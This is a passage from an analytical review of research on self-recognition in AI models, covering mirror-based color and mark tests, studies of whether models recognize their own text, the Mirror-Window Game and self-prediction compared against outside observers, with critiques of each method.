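Unlike those algorithms, language models were trained on a great deal of text about games. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* mentions that when GPT-4 was given a description of the body discovery task, its responses were mostly statements that it lacked the capability or questions about how the signals mapped onto the body. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 had only a description and nothing to act on.

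*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested whether models could reach a goal in a grid without being told which entity they controlled. People first find out which entity they are and then head for the goal. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this efficiently, with nearly optimal performance. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, failed to do so efficiently, but o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded.

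The study links the loss to reasoning and the recovery to more advanced training, such as training that lets a model backtrack in its reasoning. This is hard to establish with three models that differ in size and in much of their training, since any of these differences could explain a failure in one of them. An experimenter could isolate the effect of reasoning by running a single model on the same grids with its reasoning switched on and off.

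It would also help to know how o4-mini failed. It may have skipped the step of identifying which entity it controlled, or it may have identified the right one and then planned badly. Only the first error concerns self-location. Asking the model to name its entity after each move would distinguish the two, though the question might prompt it to find out. An experimenter could avoid this hint by switching control to another entity halfway through and counting how many moves the model needs to recover, as in the two-token game.

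### Learning one's color from a mirror

In the grid task, the agent only has to find the entity that responds. In the benchmark by Ziliotto and colleagues, it also has to learn the color of its body from a mirror. A vision-language model steers a humanoid robot and sees the room from the robot's point of view. At every step, it receives the current image, its position and a short written record of its recent actions. It replies with a move forward or backward, a turn of 30 degrees, or "done", and gives its guess at its own color. To succeed, it must reach the one of three cubes that matches its body color and reply "done" within 100 steps.

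Ziliotto and colleagues ran five versions:

- *Mirror.* The room contains a mirror without a frame or label.
- *No mirror.* Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to identify its color "using mirror evidence".
- *False color.* The mirror is back, but the instructions begin by telling the model that it is a robot of some other color.
- *Other robots.* Between one and six other robots move around the room, sometimes in the same color as the agent. They appear both directly and in the mirror.
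- *Clutter.* Other robots and objects partly block the reflection. There is no cube to choose, and the model succeeds if it gives its true color when it stops.

Each of eight models played 21 episodes of each version, 840 in all. The table gives the share of episodes in which they succeeded.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False color | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
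| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

One episode changes a score by almost 0.05, and the standard errors go up to 0.11, so small differences in the table mean very little. A model that always picks a cube at random would score 0.33 in the first four versions. Some models score far below this because an episode that never ends in "done" counts as a failure.

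Success alone doesn't show how a model reached the right cube, so Ziliotto and colleagues also recorded how many steps it took, whether the mirror came into view before the decision, and whether it did so in the successful episodes. They also recorded whether the model ever named its true color before the end, and how often it named a color before the mirror had come into view, which they call the confabulation rate.

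These measures show that a model can see the mirror and name its own color correctly but still fail the task. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every episode of the basic version and named its own color correctly in 91 percent of them, but it reached the right cube in only 57 percent. Ministral 3 14B named its color correctly in 67 percent and succeeded in 10 percent. Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extract and use the information in the reflection. For Ministral, it fits the data better to say that the model often identified its color but seldom finished the task. It said "done" in only 3 of the 21 episodes, and it was right in 2 of those.

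### The score without a mirror

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 19 of 21 episodes with the mirror (score 0.905, standard error 0.066). Without the mirror, it should have done no better than chance, or 7 episodes, but it succeeded in 11 (score 0.524, standard error 0.112).

The best-scoring model may have been lucky. A model that guesses among three cubes has a 5.6 percent chance of getting at least 11 out of 21 right. If all eight models had guessed in every episode, the chance that at least one would do this well would have been about 37 percent.

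If it was luck, the mirror still did most of the work. Suppose that the model uses the mirror in some share u of the episodes, always gets those right, and guesses in the rest. With a one-in-three chance for each guess,

0.905 = u + (1 − u) × 0.333

which gives u = 0.86. If the model's real rate of success without the mirror is 0.524, u falls to 0.80. The difference between the two scores is also almost three times its standard error.

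The calculation fails, however, if something other than the mirror revealed the color, because the same clue could also have led to successes when the mirror was present. The model's early statements suggest this may have happened. In 13 episodes of the basic version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a color before the mirror came into view. The published rates imply that at least 9 of these statements were correct, whereas guessing at random among the three cubes' colors would get about 4 right.

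One harmless explanation is that the simulator's record of when the mirror was in view missed some glimpses of the reflection. This fits the results from the version with other robots, where 9 of the model's 10 early statements were wrong. The model may have seen another robot and assumed it was looking at itself. With no other robots in the room, that assumption would have been correct, because any robot it glimpsed would have been its own reflection. But missed glimpses can't explain correct choices in a room without a mirror, so those would have to be luck.

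Repainting the robot mid-episode would help show whether the model relies on the mirror or on another clue tied to the robot's original color. The experimenter repaints the robot after the model has seen the mirror and leaves the rest of the room unchanged. A model that relies on the mirror should choose the cube of the new color if it looks again, and the old one if it doesn't. A model that relies on the other clue would choose the old cube even after a second look.

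The version without a mirror also tests whether a model withholds an answer when it lacks evidence. The model is instructed to keep exploring if it is uncertain and not to invent visual evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a color in all 21 episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named one in 20 and chose after 15 steps on average. GPT 5.1 named a color in only 8 and kept exploring for 98 steps on average. It never named the right color, although it picked the right cube 4 times. The instructions may have caused some of the confabulation, because they call for an answer based on a mirror that isn't there. A better control would let the model answer "can't tell" and count that as correct.

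### A false color, other robots and clutter

Being told a false color lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score more than any other model's, from 0.905 to 0.143, with a standard error of 0.078, even though it had the mirror in view in every episode. It stated a wrong color before seeing the mirror in 8 episodes, and later named the right color in only 1 of them. GPT 5.1 scored 0.524 with and without the false statement.

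This test shows whether a model follows its instructions or its visual input when the two disagree. Following the instructions is not obviously a mistake about itself, because developers train models to do so and the false statement is in the first line. To check whether the problem is specific to the self, the experimenter could make a similar false statement about something else, such as telling the model that a blue door is red and asking it to go to the cube that matches the door. A model that follows the text over its visual input in both cases has a general preference for text, while one that errs only about its own body has a more specific weakness.

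Adding other robots to the room should make it harder for the agent to tell which reflection is its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in this setting, at 0.714 (standard error 0.101), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each had one fewer success. Unexpectedly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.43 in the room with just a mirror. The difference is a little under two standard errors, so it may be chance.

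Ziliotto and colleagues designed this version so that an agent would have to find the reflection that responds to its own actions. But the model sees only one image at a time and knows about earlier steps only from text, so it can't easily compare movements. It also has easier ways to succeed. When its camera faces the mirror squarely, its reflection appears in the middle of the image. The other robots can appear twice, directly and in the mirror, whereas the agent sees its full body only in the mirror. The agent could use either fact to identify its reflection without moving. It can also pick another robot's reflection and still reach the right cube, if that robot and the agent happen to share a color.

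A screen could be used to make the agent rely on movement to identify itself. It could show two robots of different colors side by side, one copying the agent live and the other replaying the agent's movements from an earlier episode, as in the cursor studies with animals. At each step, the model would need several recent images to tell which robot had followed its last few moves. Position and appearance would not help, so a model that kept choosing the live robot would have to be using the contingency between its own moves and the robot's.

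In the cluttered room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.476 and every other model scored 0.24 or less. Guessing among the ten possible colors would give 0.10. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-identification breaks down when the reflection is partly hidden. A simpler explanation may be that they changed the instructions. In this version they asked the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, but not to find out its own color, although every reply had to include an identification. Many models ended with "unknown", which is a reasonable answer from an agent that was observing the others as instructed. Repeating the test in the same room with the original instruction would show how much of the drop comes from the clutter.

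### Taking away the hints

In all four versions with cubes, the instructions mention mirror evidence. Guo and colleagues tested what happens without such hints. In MirrorBench, the agent controls a hand in front of a mirror and has to move it to a mark on its own body, which is closer to Gallup's test than choosing a cube is. The hand can move in six directions. The room stays the same at all four levels of the test, and only the instructions change:

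- *Level 0:* the instructions mention the mirror and set out how to reason about it, step by step.
- *Level 1:* they mention the mirror but leave the reasoning to the model.
- *Level 2:* they don't mention the mirror.
- *Level 3:* they also don't say that the mark is on the agent's own body.

Guo and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows the success rates of the seven that did best at Level 0.

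| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other eleven models were GPT-4o Mini, four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, three sizes of InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 and two versions of LLaVA-1.6. None succeeded in more than 10 percent of episodes at any level. People using the same images and the same six moves always succeeded, while random moves succeeded 1.5 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3 percent at Level 3 is therefore little better than random.

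The kind of error the models made is more informative than their failure rate. A mirror reverses only the direction toward and away from the glass. Suppose the mark is on the agent's left shoulder and the hand starts low and to the right. An agent that mistakes the reflected body for its target will correctly move the hand up and to the left, but will then push it forward, toward the glass and away from its own shoulder. Guo and colleagues describe this confusion and use it to explain why some models did worse than random moves.

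Their measure of final progress shows the effect. If d₀ is the distance from hand to mark at the start, d_T the distance at the end, and d_th the distance that counts as a touch, then

final progress = 1 − (d_T − d_th) / (d₀ − d_th)

The score is 1 for a touch, 0 for no progress, and negative if the hand ends up farther from the mark than it began. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.71 at Level 0 and −1.07 at Level 2, meaning its hand finished, on average, about twice as far from the mark as it had started. The room was identical at both levels. The model could evidently locate the mark when it knew about the mirror, but it moved the wrong way when it didn't.

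The scores of zero at Level 2 depend partly on the time limit. An agent gets ten steps more than the shortest route requires, and each wrong step uses up two, so it can make five mistakes and still finish. People managed within this limit, but they had a lifetime of experience with mirrors, and even the chimpanzees in Gallup's experiment had ten days with one. An agent that could learn what a mirror is by moving its hand and watching the result may not have had time to do so. Running the same levels with several hundred steps would show whether any of the models eventually discover the mirror.

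The results also fit poorly with Guo and colleagues' claim that success at one level implies competence at the level below, because GPT-4.1 succeeded more often without the step-by-step guidance than with it.

Both benchmarks tested models available by May 2026, and many of those in MirrorBench are much older. Later models may score higher.

### What a model already knows about mirrors

An animal that passes the mark test has had to find out for itself what a mirror does, whereas a vision-language model has seen mirrors described and pictured throughout its training and has very probably read about chimpanzees with red dye on their brows. Ziliotto and colleagues concede that their models may rely partly on such knowledge, and they left the mirror without a frame or label to reduce this. But their instructions still use the word "mirror", which weakens the precaution. In MirrorBench, dropping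 that word reduced every model's success rate to zero. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on both. Still, a high score in the color task can't be evidence that a model discovers mirrors unprompted.

The models' performance also seems to depend on whether the body in the mirror is human or robotic. Guo and colleagues gave the models human bodies in some scenes and robot bodies in others, and the average score across all measures was lower for robots at every level. They attribute this to training data that mostly shows people. At Level 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of 0.54 with human bodies and 0.17 with robot bodies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with robots (0.61) than with humans (0.46).

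A pass is informative even if the model already knows from training that mirrors show whoever stands in front of them, which is a fact about the environment. The model can learn that it is green in this particular episode only from the image. If it then chooses the green cube, it has used a fact about its body to act.

The more serious difficulty is that the model might use the fact without representing it as a fact about itself. The instructions nearly tell the model to find the mirror, read the color of the robot in it, and go to the cube of that color. A program could follow these steps just as it would match a cube to a painting on the wall. One way to tell the difference is to give the model a second task after it has seen the mirror, with a rule that doesn't mention mirrors or cubes, such as "green robots must stay out of the left-hand room". A model that has only followed the steps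 would have no reason to apply the rule to itself. In a matched version, the model would learn another robot's color through a window. The rule should then affect what the model expects that robot to do, but not where the model itself goes.

A window could also test whether the model checks what it is looking at. The experimenter replaces the mirror with a plain pane of glass, behind which stands a second robot of the same build and a different color. A model that relies on what it has read about mirrors may well report the second robot's color as its own. To avoid the error, it would have to move and see whether the figure moves with it. (The Mirror-Window Game puts a similar choice to language models in text.)

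To completely remove the advantage of having read about mirrors, an experimenter would need a device that no training text describes. For example, a panel could show the agent's color only while the agent is turning left, and random colors otherwise. The agent could learn its color from the panel only by noticing how the panel responds to its own turns. Adding a second panel that responds to another robot's turns would test whether the agent can distinguish its own color from the other robot's.

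## Recognizing one's own text and marking it

Tests of language models usually use text in place of a mirror, since most of these models have no body to inspect. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token is added to the input it reads before writing the next. The model therefore reads its own output, and a tester can check whether it can tell that output from someone else's.

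In a chat, the software around the model labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model) or the system (the operator's instructions). These labels spoil the simplest version of the test, in which a tester inserts a strange sentence into one of the assistant's earlier messages and asks the model who wrote it. The model can answer from the label alone, so its answer doesn't show whether it recognizes its own text.

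### What the role label gives away

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured how much a message's role label affects whether a model claims the text as its own. They placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's message, and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message. The text didn't have to be the model's own work, so the model was identifying whose turn it was rather than who wrote the text. Seven of the 25 models followed the label like this.

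The models also use the label when nobody asks about authorship. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message states that they have chosen the secret number. If the assistant wrote that message, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. Li and colleagues altered the small part of the models' internal activity that distinguishes the two labels. This changed the answer to the authorship question and, in all five setups where the game had worked beforehand, also shifted the role the model took. So these models use one stored fact in two unrelated tasks, as the two-token program had to do when a hunter appeared. But they receive that fact with their input, just as a game-playing program receives its own key presses through a dedicated channel.

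To test whether a model recognizes its own writing, researchers have to remove the label that shows who wrote it. Most studies do this by quoting the candidate texts in a user's message.

### Two studies from 2024 with opposite conclusions

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had three models summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. GPT-4 picked its own 73.5 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50 percent, although Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones. When the models saw a single summary and had to answer yes or no, only GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others to any useful degree, and it seldom answered yes, even for its own.

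After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries with more than 90 percent accuracy. This is weak evidence of a self-model, since the same examples could presumably teach some other program to sort the summaries equally well. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text, and do not claim that the model has any representation of itself.

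Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested self-recognition with questions modeled on a bank's security questions. Ten models wrote questions meant to draw out answers they could recognize as their own. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker. Some models scored over 90 percent on particular questions, often because their answers had a distinctive opening or layout, but none recognized itself consistently. The models mostly picked the answer that seemed best, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers.

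A shared preference for better answers makes strong models look good at self-recognition and weak ones look bad at it. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's about 30 percent of the time. Suppose both judges choose Opus's answer with probability q. Opus is then right with probability q and GPT-3.5 with probability 1 − q, so their average accuracy is 0.50. The actual average is 0.59. The extra 0.09 might come from self-recognition, but it might also arise because GPT-3.5 is a less reliable judge of quality. If GPT-3.5 had chosen at random, the average would have risen to 0.69.

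### Guessing a famous name

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) examined the disagreement in *Know Thyself?* by testing ten newer models. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged all the texts in two tasks.

In one task, each of ten models had to identify whether it had written a given text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would be right 90 percent of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones, which Bai and colleagues count as failure.

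However, a model can fall below 90 percent and still recognize its own writing to some extent. Suppose it claims 60 percent of its own texts and 30 percent of everyone else's. Its accuracy is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.69

which is far below the score for always answering "no", even though the model is twice as likely to claim a text that it wrote. Giving equal weight to its own texts and the others would raise its score to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Bai and colleagues do report that the models which claimed a lot of text did so regardless of who had written it, so these models probably weren't like the one in my example. But the comparison with 90 percent doesn't show that.

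In the other task, each model had to pick the author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10 and 11 percent for both text lengths, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. For the long texts, 97.7 percent of the answers were GPT or Claude models, although those models had written 40 percent of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

This preference for well-known names can look like self-recognition. If GPT-4.1 answers "GPT-4.1" for every text, it will get a perfect score when a tester checks only its answers about its own texts. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 did always name itself.

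A model might also know its own style well but pick the wrong name from a list if it doesn't know what it is called. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it had not learned of any such model. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 said it was Claude in half of the trials.

### What is left when the rival is equally good

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, explain much of the disagreement by varying the test design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. Models did better with pairs than with single texts, probably because they could compare the two. They also tended to claim texts they thought were good. A model's results when asked which text in a pair was its own were closely related to its results when asked which was better.

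To control for differences in quality, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They estimated how well each model would distinguish its own text from that of a rival with the same rating. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Pairs | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
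| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Average of all 23 setups | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Some recognition remains, and Claude Opus 4.1 shows it in both formats. When the researchers moved single texts into the assistant's own message, all 12 models they tested scored within 0.05 of chance. A role label that marks every text as the model's own may well outweigh any cues in the style.

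A model may not find two texts equally good even if they have equal ratings. Training shapes both how a model writes and what it prefers to read, so it may prefer its own summaries to those of an equally rated rival and claim them for that reason. Cases where a model claims the text it likes less would be the most informative. Length is another possible cue. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Llama 3 8B became worse at picking out its own text once the researchers equalized the lengths.

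St. Amand and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim text written by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. The trained model then claimed Qwen's text in formats not used in training, and when it ranked answers as a judge, it moved Qwen's up by 1.14 places on average. A little training can evidently make a model identify another model's style as its own.

### Familiar style

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) describes a case in which a model used style as a proxy for authorship. Llama-3.1-70B read one-sentence news summaries, about 30 from each source, and judged whether it had written them. It gave its own ordinary summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and gave about the same probability to summaries written by its base model, the version before assistant training. It gave only 0.05 to summaries it had written while playing a pirate.

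Whether Llama claimed a summary as its own depended on the character it was playing when it judged the summary. It usually claimed summaries it had written as that same character. When playing a pirate, it also claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but when playing a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. The same weights had written all of these summaries. Llama had no record of writing them, so it could only judge whether they sounded like the character it was playing at the time.

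An agent's self-model can include knowledge of its own style, as the cleaner wrasse's included knowledge of its own face. But a language model may not need a stored description of its style to recognize its own text, because it is built to predict text and usually predicts its own easily. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each was more certain about the next token in its own answers than in any other model's. A model could therefore label any text it predicts easily as its own, and often be right, without representing an author.

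That rule can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B classified well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, although it had memorized them and could predict them with very little uncertainty. Human-written news summaries tended to be easier for Ministral 3 8B to predict than its own summaries, according to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026).

A tester could separate style from authorship by having a second model imitate the tested model's ordinary style and having the tested model write in a style it rarely uses. A model that judges by style will label the imitation as its own and its own text as another's. It is hard to see how any model could do better without a record of having written either text, which is a reason to doubt that authorship tests on old text can show much more than knowledge of style.

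### Finding an edit

Edit detection tests a more specific ability. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, had a model alter part of it, and asked the model that wrote the story to find the altered part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the writing models did better than chance, though the results varied a lot between pairs of models. They did worse on longer stories and had most trouble with changes near the beginning or end.

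A careful reader who had not written the story might show the same pattern. An insertion in the middle creates two places where the style or plot may jump, while an insertion at the beginning or end creates only one. Giving the same stories to an equally capable third model would test this. The results would suggest that the author model has information about its own writing only if it outperformed the third model.

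G. and Lindsey studied a case in which the model may have evidence beyond the text itself. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started the answer for it with "Haggis is". After finishing the answer, the model had to report whether someone else had written the beginning. In the five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it put the probability that someone else had at between 0.56 and 0.99. The verdict depended on internal activity from when the model had read the question, which G. and Lindsey think holds its intended topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that models might recognize their output by checking it against an earlier intention. A verdict reached this way would draw on real information about the model, although anyone who knows which foods Llama usually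 picks could reach the same verdict from the text alone.

### The Mirror-Window Game

The Mirror-Window Game requires the model to act, so it is closer to Gallup's test than a quiz about old texts is. On each turn, the model emits one token, in practice a word or short string. The next message shows this token beside one from another source, under the labels "Source 1" and "Source 2". The model's own source is the "mirror" and the other is the "window". The labels are assigned at random and stay the same throughout the game. Both tokens appear inside the assistant's message, so the role label doesn't help the model tell them apart. The model can play for up to 20 turns and has one guess, which it makes by emitting "1" or "2".

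Many of the players reason in writing before they output a token, but this reasoning is gone by the next turn, so the player sees two words and has no record of which one it chose.

The game's designers had two winning strategies in mind. In *marking*, the player emits something so odd that only a player trying to be recognized would emit it, and later picks the source containing it. In *message passing*, the player sends its later self a message, for example by emitting "I'm", "the" and "mirror" on successive turns. Both strategies require the player to foresee that it won't know which source is its own, and later to work out what it would have done to prepare.

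Claude Opus 4.6, playing with reasoning, did very well until the window became a close copy.

| What the window showed | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Fixed lists of words that various models had emitted outside the game | Nearly perfect |
| Fixed lists that Opus itself had emitted outside the game | Well above chance |
| Words from Opus's earlier games, in random order | Well above chance |
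| Words from a live model continuing the pattern on the screen | Well above chance |
| The same, but Opus learns that the window is a copy of itself | Chance |
| Copies of Opus's own words, except in the latest turns | Chance |
| A second Opus playing the same game | Chance |

Opus's successes seem to come from style. It produced words like "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", much as it does outside the game, and picked the source with the more ornate vocabulary. When the window contained shuffled words from its earlier games, it noticed that only its own source kept to a theme. It used arbitrary markers in fewer than 10 percent of games. The fifth row of the table also points to style, because a player told that the window is a copy has reason to stop trusting its taste in words but no reason to abandon a mark.

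The copying window makes the task hard. In the published games, its older words turn into copies of the player's, so only the last one to three turns differ. A player that marks its text therefore has to guess before the window copies the mark. In one game, Opus produced "Defenestration" and then "Quizzaciously", and the window had not yet copied either word. Opus still chose the window, because "Ephemeral" and "Petrichor" seemed more to its taste.

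We can learn very little about Opus from the last row. If both copies see the same screen and choose their words in the same way, nothing on the screen is evidence for one source over the other, so a player that doesn't remember its choices can't win more than half the time on average.

### Making a mark and using it

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked its own text far more often than Opus, using unusual tokens such as "zyzzyva" and "zxqv9" in over 70 percent of cases. But its guesses were no better than chance, with or without a marker.

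A very simple rule would have done much better. Suppose that the player leaves a marker in 70 percent of games and the window never contains one. A player that picks the source with the marker, and tosses a coin when there is none, wins

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

or 85 percent of games. GPT-5.4 produced the evidence and then failed to use it.

In one of its games, for example, GPT-5.4 emitted "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the window showed "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". In its reasoning, which OpenAI releases only in edited form, GPT-5.4 had planned to choose something distinctive so that it could recognize itself later. When it came to guess, it reasoned that if someone asked it for a word, it would probably pick something like "Nebula" or "Aurora", so it chose the window. This fairly describes how OpenAI's models behave outside the game, but GPT-5.4 needed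 to predict its own behavior while playing.

So making a mark and using one are separate abilities. A model may use unusual words only because it has been told that it must pick out its own output. Marking seems the more impressive ability because it looks like planning for a time when the model won't know which text it wrote. To check, a tester could tell the model in half of the games that the next screen will show which output is its own. A model that marks its output so that it can be recognized should stop doing so in those games.

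### A self-model or a theory of the game

Using a mark may not require much of a self-model either. Someone who knows the rules can reason that only the player, not the window, is trying to stand out, so the more unusual source is probably the player. A spectator could apply this theory of how people or programs play the game just as well. The player only has to add that it is the player, which it was already told in the instructions.

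The natural control is to show finished games to a spectator, ideally another copy of the same model, and ask which source was the player. If the spectator does as well as the player did, the player's success is no evidence of privileged access. A tester could also apply the matched-other swap by asking the player about its own game and about one that a second copy played. For GPT-5.4, the spectator might even do better than the player, because it would not be misled by an idea of which words GPT-5.4 usually prefers.

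Because the model loses its reasoning between turns, another worry is that the game is really a test of memory. If GPT-5.4 could still read its plan to emit "zymoglyph", it would only have to look for that word on the screen. A chimpanzee at a mirror has less to remember, because it feels its arm move while it watches the image. By the time a player in this game sees the resulting screen, it no longer knows which word it chose.

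A player that has forgotten its choice can still succeed at the game, as the 85 percent rule shows, but it has to infer what it chose. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from memory, a tester could give some players back the exact word they had emitted and others only their intention, such as "emit something rare". A player that succeeds with the word but fails with the intention can match strings but can't work out what its own plan would have led it to do.

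None of the models tried message passing. A player can also win without a mark or a message by looking back at what was on the screen before any earlier turn and judging which of the next two words it would have emitted. GPT-5.4 tried something like this but imagined the wrong situation. A tester could measure this ability directly by giving the model the game's opening instructions in a new conversation and asking it to predict its first token without playing. If it predicts "Aurora" but emits "sesquipedalian" when playing, it will look for its own words in the wrong source.

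## Predicting one's own behavior better than an outside observer can

A language model that correctly predicts its own first word in the Mirror-Window Game might know something about itself, or it might only know how language models usually begin. To tell these apart, researchers use an *outside observer control*, in which a second system predicts the same behavior from the same public evidence but without access to the first model's internal states. The spectator suggested for that game works the same way.

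### What the comparison measures

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example of privileged access. People know whether they are hungry without watching themselves, while others have to rely on their faces, their words or a measurement. For a language model to have privileged access to information, the paper requires that the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who knows only the texts going in and out can't reliably do so.

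Suppose a model answers 100 questions with A or B and picks A on 70 of them. It predicts its choices beforehand and gets 82 right, which beats the 70 it would get by always predicting A. An observer that has studied the model's earlier answers then predicts the same choices. If the observer also gets 82, the model has shown no privileged access. Suppose instead that the observer gets 75, with both right on 67 questions, only the model right on 15, and only the observer right on 8. Two equally good predictors would split those 23 questions at random, and the model would win at least 15 of them about one time in ten. A lead of 7 percentage points on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence, though results in the same proportions on 1,000 questions would be very strong evidence.

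The observer might also do worse because it is a poor predictor in general. To check, the tester has each model predict both itself and the other. If one model is the better forecaster, it should predict both more accurately, whereas if each has privileged access to itself, each should predict itself more accurately than the other model does.

### Llama and GPT-4o predict each other

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in both directions. Their questions began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt such as an unfinished sentence, and then asked for a property of the model's answer, such as its second letter. If they had asked for the answer itself, the model could have ignored the opening words and just completed the sentence. Other questions asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that brought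 in more money. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common property. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 such questions, with answers taken from its own behavior. The training questions used six kinds of prompt, including sequences of countries, and the test questions used six others, including sequences of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

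The observer was a different model trained on the same number and mix of questions, with answers taken from the first model's behavior.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the other model did, by 16.7 and 12.8 percentage points, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-3.5's lead was only 0.8 points. Giving the observer more examples didn't help much. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior leveled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples.

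The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. A model that names a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent should predict "a" as the second letter with 70 percent probability. On animal sequences, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in these predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. The improvement from self-prediction training is surprising because the training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt, without its frequency.

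Binder and colleagues next changed the behavior the model had learned to predict. They trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, without any hypothetical questions. This changed some of GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4 percent of the time and its old answers 21.7 percent.

Memory of the earlier training can't easily explain this, since that training described the old behavior. But the new answers may have been easier to guess. We could rule that out if the predictions GPT-4o made before the change fit the old answers better than the new ones on the same prompts.

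The models' ability to predict themselves was narrow. They could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response better than by guessing the most common outcome. Llama learned to predict whether it would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5 percent accuracy against a baseline of 50, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5 percent. The training also did not clearly help models with tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues concede that where self-prediction did work, one could find the answer by running the model.

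### Why the observer should be a near-twin

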